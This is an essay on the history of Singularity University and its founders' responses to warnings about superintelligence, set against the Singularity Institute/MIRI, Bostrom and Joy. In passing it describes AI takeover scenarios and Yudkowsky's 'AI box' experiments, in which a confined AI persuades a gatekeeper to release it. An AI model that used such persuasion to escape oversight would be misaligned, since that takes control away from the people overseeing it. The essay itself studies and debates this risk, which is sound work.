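# Singularity University and AI risk: from Kurzweil's optimism to the debates of 2026

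## Kurzweil's Singularity and the founding of Singularity University, to 2009

Singularity University (SU) is an American education company that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and biotechnology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 and announced it in 2009. Its legal name is now Singularity Education Group. It sells courses and consulting and runs an incubator for start-ups, but it has no accreditation and no academic programmes.

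Kurzweil made his name with machines that recognise patterns, including the first reading machine for the blind, and later with books forecasting the future of computing. Diamandis had founded the X Prize Foundation, which offers cash prizes for solving hard technical problems. His outlook, the abundance framing, is that technology can meet everyone's basic needs and that fear keeps people from seeing this. The company's name comes from Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades. That forecast raises the question of what happens to people afterwards. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, might cure diseases and end poverty. It might also pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The outcome depends heavily on alignment, which means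 making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value.

### Two senses of "Singularity"

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. In this sense of the term, known as accelerating change, the transformation comes from exponential improvement in technology.

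The other sense is the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that outdid every human at such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a short history posted on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky favoured this sense. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit for the study of self-improving AI, in 2000. The institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006, sold it to SU in December 2012, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a month later.

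Each sense encourages a different attitude to danger. If many technologies improve together over decades, in thousands of firms and laboratories, people can meet each new hazard while it is still small, build defences from the same technologies that produced it, and have time to correct harmful mistakes. This suggests steering progress as it happens. If a single AI system improves itself past human level in a short time, its builders may get no second try, and the outcome depends on how they designed it beforehand. That suggests solving the safety problem before the machine exists, and perhaps holding the machine back until someone has.

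The two ideas are compatible, though, and Kurzweil held both.

### From exponential growth to 2045

Kurzweil begins by arguing that almost every forecaster makes the mistake of projecting the current pace of change forward in a straight line. He gives the example of a lake where lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water and double every few days. The owner has seen only small patches for months, so he thinks it is safe to take a holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, and when he returns a few weeks later, they cover the whole lake and the fish are dead.

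Kurzweil claims that information technology grows exponentially. In 2005 he estimated that its power was doubling about every year and that the doubling time was shrinking, because a technology attracts more investment as it gets cheaper. He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. Singularity University later taught its students about "exponential technologies", fields such as computing and gene sequencing whose price and performance improve by a steady percentage each year.

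Kurzweil estimated that about 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what a human brain does, and he expected computers to reach that level well before 2020. Brain scanning was also improving exponentially, so he expected researchers to have working models of every brain region within two decades and to turn them into software by the mid-2020s. He predicted that, with this hardware and software, a computer would pass the Turing test by about 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it could not tell it from a person.

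A machine at that level would have advantages that no brain has. It could copy what it knows to other machines, run on circuits millions of times faster than neurons, and read and rewrite its own design. Kurzweil accepts the logic of this argument, which is Good's, but disputes its timing. He writes that a hundred people from a shopping mall would not get far if asked to improve human intelligence, even with the plans in front of them, though a hundred scientists and engineers with the right training might. A machine that has just passed the Turing test resembles the people from the mall, so Kurzweil expects a period of consolidation after 2029 before any runaway growth.

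During those years, people are supposed to catch up through what Kurzweil calls a merger. Microscopic robots called nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. The biological part of the mind has a fixed capacity of roughly a hundred trillion connections, but the artificial part would at least double in power each year and eventually do most of the thinking. Humans and machines would therefore not be rival camps. The merger is central to the Singularity as Kurzweil (2006) explains it in *Reinventing humanity*.

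Kurzweil derives the date of 2045 from a calculation about computing capacity. He estimates the combined capacity of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He projects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's purchases will roughly equal the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he projects, a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's purchases will equal a billion times that combined human capacity. He judges this change profound enough to call the Singularity.

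So 2045 marks a quantity of computation, not a particular event. The date also depends heavily on the claim that growth speeds up. A billionfold gain takes about thirty doublings, and to fit between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, they would have to come about every six months, twice the pace Kurzweil reported in 2005.

### Dangers and defences

Kurzweil left the dangers out of his first book, written in the 1980s, because he did not want to give anyone ideas about engineering diseases. His 2005 book has a long chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mainly means "strong AI", his term for AI that exceeds human intelligence. He classes all three technologies as existential risks, a category he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though with some hesitation about genetics.

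Genetic engineering is the nearest threat. Kurzweil cites a 2001 experiment in Australia in which researchers altered the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that the existing vaccine could not stop. A designed human virus that spread easily, incubated for a long time and killed nearly everyone it infected would be far worse than anything in nature. He expected antiviral nanobots to eliminate this danger in the 2020s.

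Nanobots would have to copy themselves to be numerous enough to be useful. If the copying ran out of control, they could consume living matter for its carbon, a scenario known as "gray goo". Kurzweil calculates that about 130 doublings would use up the Earth's biomass. At a hundred seconds per doubling, that would take three and a half hours, although spreading around the globe would take weeks. A malicious designer could avoid this delay by having the nanobots spread thinly before multiplying, and the destructive phase would then last about ninety minutes.

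Against these two threats he has a fairly concrete programme:

- much more money for defensive technology, beginning with antiviral drugs; he told Congress that tens of billions of dollars a year would be appropriate
- faster approval of medical treatments, since regulation slows the defenders and not the attackers
- random blood testing around the world to catch new pathogens early
- a "broadcast architecture" for nanotechnology, in which devices cannot copy themselves without instructions from a secure central server
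- a planetary immune system of defensive nanobots, which would eventually have to replicate as well

Kurzweil concedes that a determined opponent could defeat any of the technical safeguards, and that a hacker might turn the immune system against the world it protects. He still thinks the world, like a person, would be worse off without an immune system.

In Kurzweil's scheme, each technology guards against the one before it. Nanobots stop engineered viruses, and strong AI stops rogue nanobots, but no later technology guards against strong AI. Safeguards like the broadcast architecture work only because the devices they restrain are unintelligent, and Kurzweil writes that "there will be no absolute protection against strong AI". He considers Yudkowsky's proposals for "friendly AI", which would build concern for humans into the first design, useful for discussion but unable, as of 2005, to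 guarantee anything.

Kurzweil instead proposes an open market, in which AI advances by small steps and customers accept or reject each one, together with an effort to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society that builds it. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds. Despite the book's reputation for optimism, Kurzweil in 2005 was extremely pessimistic about whether anyone could control a hostile superintelligence. He was optimistic overall because he expected AI to be embedded in human bodies and brains and to share our values "because it will be us", so that the question of control would not arise.

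### Joy's case for relinquishment

Much of that chapter is a reply to Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his next book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled coming away sure that Kurzweil had understated the dangers. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay just before *Wired* magazine published it, presented Joy as departing from his industry's usual optimism.

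Joy's central concern is self-replication. An engineered organism or a nanobot can make more of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, which mostly confined them to states. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so small groups or even individuals could use them, and Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. He had a further worry about intelligent machines, which he took, with evident discomfort, from a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski that Kurzweil had quoted. Without any machine seizing power, people might hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until they depended on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

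His remedy was relinquishment: deliberately not developing technologies that are too dangerous, and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied within months that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In the book, he supports this by arguing that nanotechnology results from the general miniaturisation of machines, so there is no single project for a government to shut down. Progress comes through hundreds of small steps, each harmless and useful. He argues that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them all, and even then the least responsible people would continue the work underground, while those who might have built defences would lose the tools to do so. The sick and the poor would also go without the benefits.

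As an argument against broad bans this seems to me-proof against most objections, and Joy did not really contest it.

He later wrote to Kurzweil that he had never wanted broad relinquishment. He wanted a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology and for scientists to stop publishing the gene sequences of pathogens. Kurzweil agreed to both, but wanted the nanotechnology ban to exempt the defensive immune system and probes sent to other planetary systems. So by 2005 the two men's positions on biology and nanotechnology were close.

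Kurzweil's reply is weaker in arguing that defence will keep up with attack. His main precedent is the computer virus, which programmers have contained without much regulation. He grants that such viruses rarely kill anyone, but answers that a lethal threat would draw a far more serious response. This is a reason to expect more effort, but that effort could still fail against an attack that, on his own figures, could be over in ninety minutes.

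The gap is wider for AI, because Kurzweil's case for safety depends almost entirely on people merging with it. He assumes that powerful AI will develop inside people rather than separately from them. Yet he expects mature nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029, which leaves only a few years to complete the merger before independent machines reach our level. He also assumes that a mind keeps its human values once the artificial part does most of the thinking. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, and Kurzweil gives no argument for it when he says "it will be us". The market does not obviously help either, since customers can reject only the faults they notice.

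Narrower restraint is still possible even though a broad ban is not. Kurzweil praises the biologists who paused gene-splicing research in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. He accepts that similar moratoriums may be needed again, but he proposes none for strong AI.

### The founding of Singularity University

Three years after the book came out, Kurzweil and Diamandis founded a school based on its account of accelerating change. *The Singularity Wars* gives 2008 as the founding year, but some sources give 2009, when Kurzweil announced SU at the TED conference.

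SU began as a nonprofit based in the NASA Research Park at the Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. Google gave it $1.5 million a year, a grant it later ended. Other early backers included the investment firm ePlanet Ventures, the Kauffman Foundation and Diamandis's own X Prize Foundation. The design software company Autodesk became a corporate founder in February 2010, and the phone company Nokia did the same that November.

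The first offering was a ten-week summer course, the Graduate Studies Program, for people who wanted to learn to use technology against global challenges. That mission drew much more on the hopes in Kurzweil's book about disease and poverty than on its predictions for the 2040s. According to *The Singularity Wars*, SU mostly dealt with next-generation technology and spent little time on the transformation of human existence that Kurzweil had predicted. One reader objected in the comments that helping people contribute to accelerating change, or at least ride it, was Singularity work in Kurzweil's sense.

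## Singularity University and the Singularity Institute, 2009–2013

### What SU taught

Forty students from thirteen countries attended the first summer programme in 2009. Their main assignment, the "10 to the 9th plus" project, was to design something that could improve the lives of a billion people within a decade, Diamandis wrote in the Huffington Post's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009). In one four-hour stretch of the opening week, they heard Vint Cerf speak about the origins of the internet, Ralph Merkle about nanotechnology and the astronaut Dan Barry about high-risk scenarios in space exploration.

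According to an archived encyclopaedia entry on *Singularity University*, more than 1,200 people applied for the first forty places, and tuition cost $25,000, though most students had full or partial scholarships. By 2011 there were 2,400 applicants for eighty places.

Singularity University's curriculum had twelve tracks by 2012, according to its *SU General Briefing* (2012). Five were technology tracks: AI and robotics, nanotechnology, computer networks, biotechnology, and medicine. Five covered forecasting, design, finance, entrepreneurship, and policy, law and ethics, and two covered energy and space. Neil Jacobstein, who ran an AI company, chaired the AI track with Barry. Marc Goodman, whom SU billed as "Futurist for FBI", chaired policy, law and ethics.

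Students spent much of the summer in teams working on "grand challenges", SU's term for problems such as hunger and dirty water. The themes for 2010 were food, home energy, waste, water and space. One team designed Matternet, a network of small autonomous aircraft for the billion people without an all-season road. Another founded the car-sharing company Getaround. SU counted 25 start-ups from the first three summers. A project to prevent an AI disaster would have fitted this format badly, because success would have meant only that no disaster occurred.

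The briefing does not list AI catastrophe as a subject, though it lists only tracks, not individual lectures. The obvious people to teach it were Jacobstein, Goodman and Kurzweil, who shared the forecasting track with the forecaster Paul Saffo. In Metis Strategy's interview *Artificial Intelligence Chair At Singularity University On How AI Will Augment Human Capability*, Jacobstein said SU's purpose was to help leaders understand the "business, technical and ethical implications" of exponential technologies. SU offered a short course on security, but it dealt with information and personal security. The executive programme looked three to ten years ahead. In 2012 Kurzweil expected human-level AI in seventeen years, so even on his forecast the problem fell outside that period.

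Danger did come up in class. The Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012) is a reporter's account of a three-day executive course in Los Angeles. Barry showed the class videos of military robots and predicted that humans would become too slow for combat, so armies would make the machines autonomous. He said this would end in "Terminator". He was worried about an arms race in which people give up control of weapons, which is a different risk from a machine that pursues its own goals. Simon Levene, a venture capitalist who had paid $5,000 to attend, thought the course well worth the money but complained that ethical and regulatory issues were "just being glossed over". His complaint was about the executive course, and the ten-week programme may have handled these issues better.

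Some of SU's teachers certainly knew the arguments about existential risk. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, counted Kurzweil, Jacobstein and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel among the people it shared with SU's faculty and advisers. Goertzel had also been the Singularity Institute's director of research until 2010, but he was not an advocate for its case. That October he published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

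Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist now known for arguing that people may be unable to control advanced AI, attended SU's 2012 summer programme. His biography at The Conversation lists him as an SU alumnus of that year and a visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute, and the Lifeboat Foundation says he had a $24,000 scholarship. He went as a student, so his attendance is not evidence that SU taught AI safety.

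### *Abundance* and the argument from past fears

Diamandis set out his outlook most fully in *Abundance*, which he wrote with the journalist Steven Kotler and published in early 2012. The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number two.

*Abundance* opens with aluminium. The metal was a luxury in the mid-nineteenth century because chemists had no cheap way to separate it from its ore, and Napoleon III gave his most honoured guests aluminium cutlery. Then electrolysis made it so cheap that people now throw it away. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that scarcity is often a problem of access that technology can solve. They expect exponential technologies to make water, food, energy, education and medicine abundant in the same way by pushing down costs. Diamandis's favourite illustration was that a Masai warrior with a mobile phone had better telecommunications than the American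 president had 25 years earlier.

They give a partly neurological explanation for why so few people believe this. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, gives threats priority over other information. It evolved for immediate dangers, such as a predator that either attacks or goes away. Many modern dangers, such as a recession or a terrorist attack, are only probabilities and never go away entirely, so the amygdala stays on alert. Newspapers and broadcasters compete for attention by giving it bad news to react to.

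*Abundance* discusses technological dangers mostly in an appendix, which covers Joy's essay, bioterrorism, cybercrime and the loss of jobs to robots and AI. It agrees with Kurzweil that trying to give up dangerous technologies would fail. The only AI danger it treats at any length is unemployment, and it gives readers little idea of why anyone thought a superintelligence might kill people.

*Abundance* encourages readers to infer that fears about AI are probably exaggerated because past fears were. This argument has some force. In the 1960s, prominent scientists forecast famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people, and better crops helped prove them wrong. Someone who knew only that clever people were alarmed by AI would be right to keep that in mind.

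But the record is less reassuring than it looks, because people who can examine their own history will always find that nothing has wiped them out, whether the risks they ran were small or large. Some feared disasters also failed to arrive because people took the warnings seriously. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so that warning shouldn't be counted as a false alarm.

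The amygdala does not settle the matter either, because a bias can explain why people believe something without making it false, and other biases work in the opposite direction. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists a 2009 talk by Yudkowsky called "Cognitive biases and giant risks". In a book chapter published the year before, he had argued that people neglect disasters they have never experienced, and gave the example of flood insurance, which many people refuse to buy even at subsidised prices. The same neglect could apply to human extinction, which no one has experienced.

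Diamandis wrote in the Huffington Post that humans evolved to think "locally" and "linearly", and that SU would teach them to think exponentially. This teaching also poses a difficulty for SU, because if people underestimate exponential growth, they will underestimate how soon a dangerous AI could arrive, just as they underestimate how soon solar power will be cheap. The past record is therefore a reason for mild scepticism about any new alarm, but a poor reason to dismiss one without examining how the disaster would happen.

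### The Singularity Institute's case for danger

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) briefly describes a scenario in which someone in the next hundred years builds an AI that can improve itself and manufacture its own robots. The AI then displaces human civilisation, perhaps without hostility, by using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live.

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute's mission was originally, in 2000, to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" itself. Yudkowsky came to think later, between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

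Kurzweil accepted that machines would surpass people, and he was more confident than the institute about when. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Many forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, and experts' dates did not clearly differ from those of amateurs. The institute concluded that no one knew when it would arrive. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of 2029 falls within that range, but he had given the same year in 1999 and did not keep moving it back.

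They disagreed more seriously about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave a talk on this at the 2009 Summit. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, summarised her talk as "AGI will come fast if it comes". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Kurzweil was counting on his period of consolidation after 2029. Diamandis's book barely addresses the question.

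The writer Kevin Kelly had objected more directly that however fast a machine thinks, it must wait for the results of real-world experiments. Finding out whether a treatment extends human life, for example, means waiting for cells to metabolise and people to age. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, replied that a superior mind could learn more from each experiment, break problems into parts and run many tests at once. Kelly seems right about medicine, but his point matters less for the step that worried the institute most, because an AI that rewrites its own software needs computers rather than patients. Software experiments still take time and hardware, though, and neither man could show how much.

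The institute next claimed that intelligence does not bring good values with it. Intelligence here meant skill at achieving goals, which is compatible with almost any goal. A machine that understood human morality perfectly would still need a reason to act on it. Approximately good values might not be enough either, because a future that people would want depends on many values at once, and a machine that lacked one of them might sacrifice it completely to get more of the others.

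Kurzweil's answer was that humans would merge with the machines, which would share our values because they would be part of us. Diamandis mostly treated technology as a tool that does good or harm depending on who uses it. On that view, the danger comes from terrorists and criminals, and better education and wider prosperity should reduce their number. None of this helps if a well-meaning company builds a system that pursues something slightly different from what its designers intended.

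Finally, the institute held that a first failure might be irreversible. Bostrom had introduced the general idea at the first Summit in 2006. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) records him classifying risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probable they are. Existential risks are the extreme cases in number of people and severity, and if one occurs, there are no survivors to learn from the mistake.

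Diamandis's favourite method is poorly suited to self-improving AI. The X Prize offers money for a result and lets many teams try. Most fail, at no cost to the sponsor, and one success is enough. But with such an AI, one team's failure could be catastrophic even if many others built it safely. Kurzweil's reliance on the market has the same weakness, since it works only while every fault is small enough to correct.

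Yudkowsky had tried to show that confining such a machine would not be enough. In his "AI box" experiments, he played a confined AI that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper, and tried to persuade the gatekeeper to release him. The Timelines chronology lists three experiments, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper released him each time. But the gatekeepers were a few volunteers playing a game, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so the experiments show little more than that some people can be persuaded.

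In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He suggested, among other things, that developers could build AI as a tool that works out an answer and shows it to a person, as a map program shows a route. Such a tool would not need to act in the world. The objection shows that the institute's conclusion depends on someone building a system that acts, as well as on the system's intelligence. This is weak comfort, since people would obviously be tempted to let a tool that gives reliably good advice carry it out too.

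The institute's case was incomplete in 2012, and its argument about speed in particular relied on guesses about machines that did not exist, but Diamandis had answered very little of the case as a whole.

### The sale of the Singularity Summit

The two camps had appeared together at the Summit for six years. The first Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, with help from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. About 600 people came the following year, according to Reason (2007), which described the institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Some people attended for other reasons. According to Forbes (2009), two hedge fund managers flew from London to the 2009 event in New York because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments.

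Several people from SU spoke at the Summit over the years, including Diamandis in 2008. Kurzweil called the Summit "the premier conference on the Singularity" in a press release reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and the singularity.org domain. It gave no price. Rob Nail, SU's chief executive, said the purchase would enrich SU's educational content and expand its network. SU planned a larger Summit organised around its own tracks. Nail also said SU was "proud to support ongoing serious research on the implications of AI". Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and that the institute would change its name to prevent further confusion.

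The Singularity Institute told its supporters that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and not towards its running costs. A workshop that November, at which Yudkowsky and three others spent a week on a single mathematical problem, gives some idea of the work it had in mind. The participants estimated that the result was worth one to three papers. SU's money therefore went towards research on making AI safe, but SU had paid it to buy a conference and a name, so the payment is little evidence of how seriously SU took the danger.

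Muehlhauser summed up the change as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". After twelve years of building a community, largely through the Summit and the forum LessWrong, the institute thought it had enough supporters to find researchers among them.

The institute renamed itself MIRI on 30 January 2013. It said it chose a general name because researchers had told it they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" one. The institute had made singularity.org its main address only in mid-2012, and the domain still led to MIRI's new website in July 2013. By early August, SU was running the site there.

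Joshua Fox, who had followed the institute since 2005 and wrote *The Singularity Wars*, thought the sale of the Summit was an excellent idea. He considered the Summit off-topic for the institute and closer to SU's interests, since speakers talked about whatever technology excited them and only occasionally about an intelligence explosion. He also reported that Yudkowsky called what SU did "technoyay". One reader was delighted to see the conference go, and had found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who disagreed with it.

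Fox wrote that Kurzweil had served on the institute's board in varying capacities until 2010. A commenter, apparently Muehlhauser, doubted that Kurzweil had been a director for long or had attended more than one meeting. After reading the board's minutes, the commenter thought there had been a misunderstanding between Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson, then the executive director. Kurzweil seems to have been unaware of his seat for most of the time he held it. Although the commenter acknowledged not having been there at the time, the board seat is poor evidence that Kurzweil shared or shaped the institute's views.

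The institute had expected to co-produce the Summit with SU in some later years, but according to Timelines, SU did not continue the conference in its original form. EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, inherited some of the Summit's character. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012, organised EA Global in some years. In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI.

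## Kurzweil and the faculty answer warnings about superintelligence, 2014–2022

MIRI had described the danger to a small following, but it became widely known in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that people would find it very hard to control a machine far cleverer than themselves, so they would have to get its goals right beforehand. "We will only get one chance," he wrote. The Fiscal Times' *2029* set this line against Kurzweil's forecast. That August, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book in a tweet that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reprinted the tweet. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

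Kurzweil answered Musk and Hawking in "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", published in Time on 19 December 2014. He was SU's chancellor and a director of engineering at Google, but he was writing in a personal capacity. He acknowledged that AI might become an existential threat but argued that people could manage it. He expanded on this argument in talks and interviews over the next three years.

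### The precedent of biotechnology

Kurzweil's main evidence was a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they met to agree on safety rules. In *Time* he wrote that the rules had worked very well, with "no significant problems" in 39 years. In *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, Thompson (2017) reports him saying that no one had been harmed by abuse of biotechnology, whether accidental or deliberate.

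The figure of zero is hard to defend. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and regulators found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules. Still, his death was nothing like the plagues people had feared. Kurzweil is broadly right about the record, though it is much less clear that the rules produced that record.

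In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, Grace (2015) concluded that the dangers the biologists had in mind, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer, were close to non-existent. If so, the good record is weak evidence that the rules would have contained a real danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

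The organisers also kept military uses off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the Soviet Union planned to use the new techniques in its biological weapons work and sent three respected scientists who hid their links to it. Safety rules agreed among willing researchers could do little to stop a government that wanted weapons. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Connecticut Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did such work in 1975, and that he found it hard to imagine a repeat of Asilomar now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

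Kurzweil told Thompson that many of the biotechnology guidelines had since become law. Grace gives a different account, at least for the United States, where the National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of its grants, companies followed them voluntarily, and the federal government added no further regulation. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Grace's study, lists preventing regulation as one of the conference's plausible effects.

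The biggest difficulty for Kurzweil is that the episode began with a pause in research. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to a class of experiments, and by Grace's account everyone complied. The Asilomar conference lifted the halt seven months later but still deferred the most dangerous experiments. Kurzweil praised this pause in 2005, but in 2017 he presented Asilomar as the alternative to saying "Let's ban the technology" or "Let's slow it down", even though the biologists had begun by slowing their research. The precedent is decent evidence that scientists can agree to stop for a while, which supports his opponents' case more than his.

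Kurzweil said that people had to reinvent the rules "over and over again" as the technology improved. In January 2017 he attended a second Asilomar conference, this time on AI, whose participants endorsed a list of principles. He described many of the principles as "somewhat vague".

### AI in billions of hands

Kurzweil wrote in *Time* that in films one or two groups fight for control of "the AI", whereas real AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people. Business Insider's *KURZWEIL* quotes his example of a child in Africa whose smartphone gives "more intelligent access to knowledge" than the American president had twenty years earlier. Diamandis had used a similar example, the Masai warrior, to show that technology spreads wealth. Kurzweil was suggesting that it also spreads power, so that no single machine or owner could dominate everyone else.

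The child, however, uses an AI system without controlling it. A company trains the system, runs it on its own computers and decides when to change it. Kurzweil answered in 2017 that open-source software and falling prices would spread the technology itself. He said Google had put all its AI algorithms in the public domain with TensorFlow. But TensorFlow is a toolkit for building AI systems, and Google did not release most of the trained systems behind its products.

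Even wide distribution might not help if one developer pulled far ahead, because ordinary AI in the hands of billions of people would offer little protection against that developer's new system. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* partially transcribes a panel at the 2017 conference that included both Kurzweil and Bostrom. Bostrom said the advantages of reaching superintelligence first were so large that he could hardly see development going slowly, unless the leader was far enough ahead to stop and think. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, worried about a race in which developers cut corners on safety.

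Kurzweil's argument is stronger if progress is gradual, because competitors then stay close behind the leader and people can use nearly equal systems to check one another. It therefore depends on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and can't settle that old disagreement. Giving more people access to powerful AI also means giving it to more people who would misuse it.

### A civilisation already merged

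In the same essay Kurzweil wrote that we are already a human-machine civilisation. He told Thompson that smartphones were "brain extenders" and that the distinction between devices inside and outside the body is arbitrary. In his view, AI was therefore coming out of human society, not "some invasion from Mars", and would enhance people rather than displace them.

The machine's location may well be arbitrary, but safety depends on whether it works toward its owner's aims. An app that keeps someone scrolling at two in the morning is a close part of that person's life and still works against them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, included "Can't we just merge with the machines?" in a list of flawed suggestions for making AI safe, which *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reproduces.

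Kurzweil's timeline had also become awkward for the idea that a deep merger with people would give machines our values. At Exponential Finance, a conference for the financial industry that SU helped to run in New York in June 2015, he predicted that nanobots would connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s and that human thinking would become mostly non-biological by the late 2030s or early 2040s. He still expected human-level AI in 2029. On those dates, machines would match people before the merger went any deeper than people's use of smartphones.

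When a member of Thompson's audience asked what technologists should do about existential risk, Kurzweil was far less optimistic than his *Time* headline. He said that no subroutine could keep an AI benign, because "Intelligence is inherently uncontrollable." His strategy, which he called "not fool-proof", was for people to practise in their own society the values they wanted the future to have. He had taken nearly the same position in 2005, including the pessimism about control.

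Kurzweil could now explain how AI might learn human values. AI systems mostly learned from examples that people had produced, so they picked up human habits, including biases that engineers then had to remove. But people often don't live up to their ideals, so their behaviour is a poor record of them, and a system can learn what people value without sharing those values. Kurzweil himself mentioned an exception, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go purely by playing against itself.

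On the Asilomar panel he made a better argument for working on society. Even if technologists built the safest possible AI, he said, a totalitarian government could get hold of it. Good politics would therefore be necessary but not sufficient, since a decent government would still be in danger from an AI that nobody could control.

### A moral duty to continue

Kurzweil described three stages in thinking about technology: delight at the chance to end poverty and disease, alarm at the dangers, and finally recognition of a "moral imperative" to continue, because so much suffering remains and AI is the best means of relieving it. He cited the general record of progress in support. In *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017), he called AI a potential existential risk but said technology has historically helped people more than it has hurt them.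 Like Diamandis, he thought evolution had made people oversensitive to bad news.

The suffering is real, with more than fifty million people dying every year, and a ten-year delay in curing the main causes of death would be terrible. Bostrom had considered the harm of such delays in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", and come to the opposite conclusion. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years or more, a year's delay would lose at most a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years.

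Bostrom's calculation gives people who do not yet exist the same weight as those alive now. Someone who cares mainly about the living will accept more risk for an earlier cure, and the duty Kurzweil described makes most sense on that view. But a catastrophe would kill the living too, so even that person would want to know how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. Kurzweil estimated neither. In his words, progress should continue "while we attend to the peril", which leaves open what to do if that takes longer than building the machine.

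Kurzweil also resisted narrow restraints. Thousands of researchers had signed a 2015 letter calling for autonomous weapons to be banned, as chemical weapons are. He objected that the world can do without smallpox and anthrax, but drones capable of delivering a bomb can also deliver medicine to an African hospital. This dual use makes a ban harder to enforce but does not rule one out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits chlorine as a weapon but allows it for purifying drinking water.

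### Jacobstein's layers of control

Neil Jacobstein, a former president of SU who chaired its AI and robotics track, made the most detailed proposals of anyone on SU's faculty. New Atlas interviewed him for *One Big Question* at SU's New Zealand summit in November 2016. He thought it was too late to say "something might go wrong, let's not do it", and that people had "a reasonable shot" at managing the risk. He thought this would require continual research on verification, validity, security and control.

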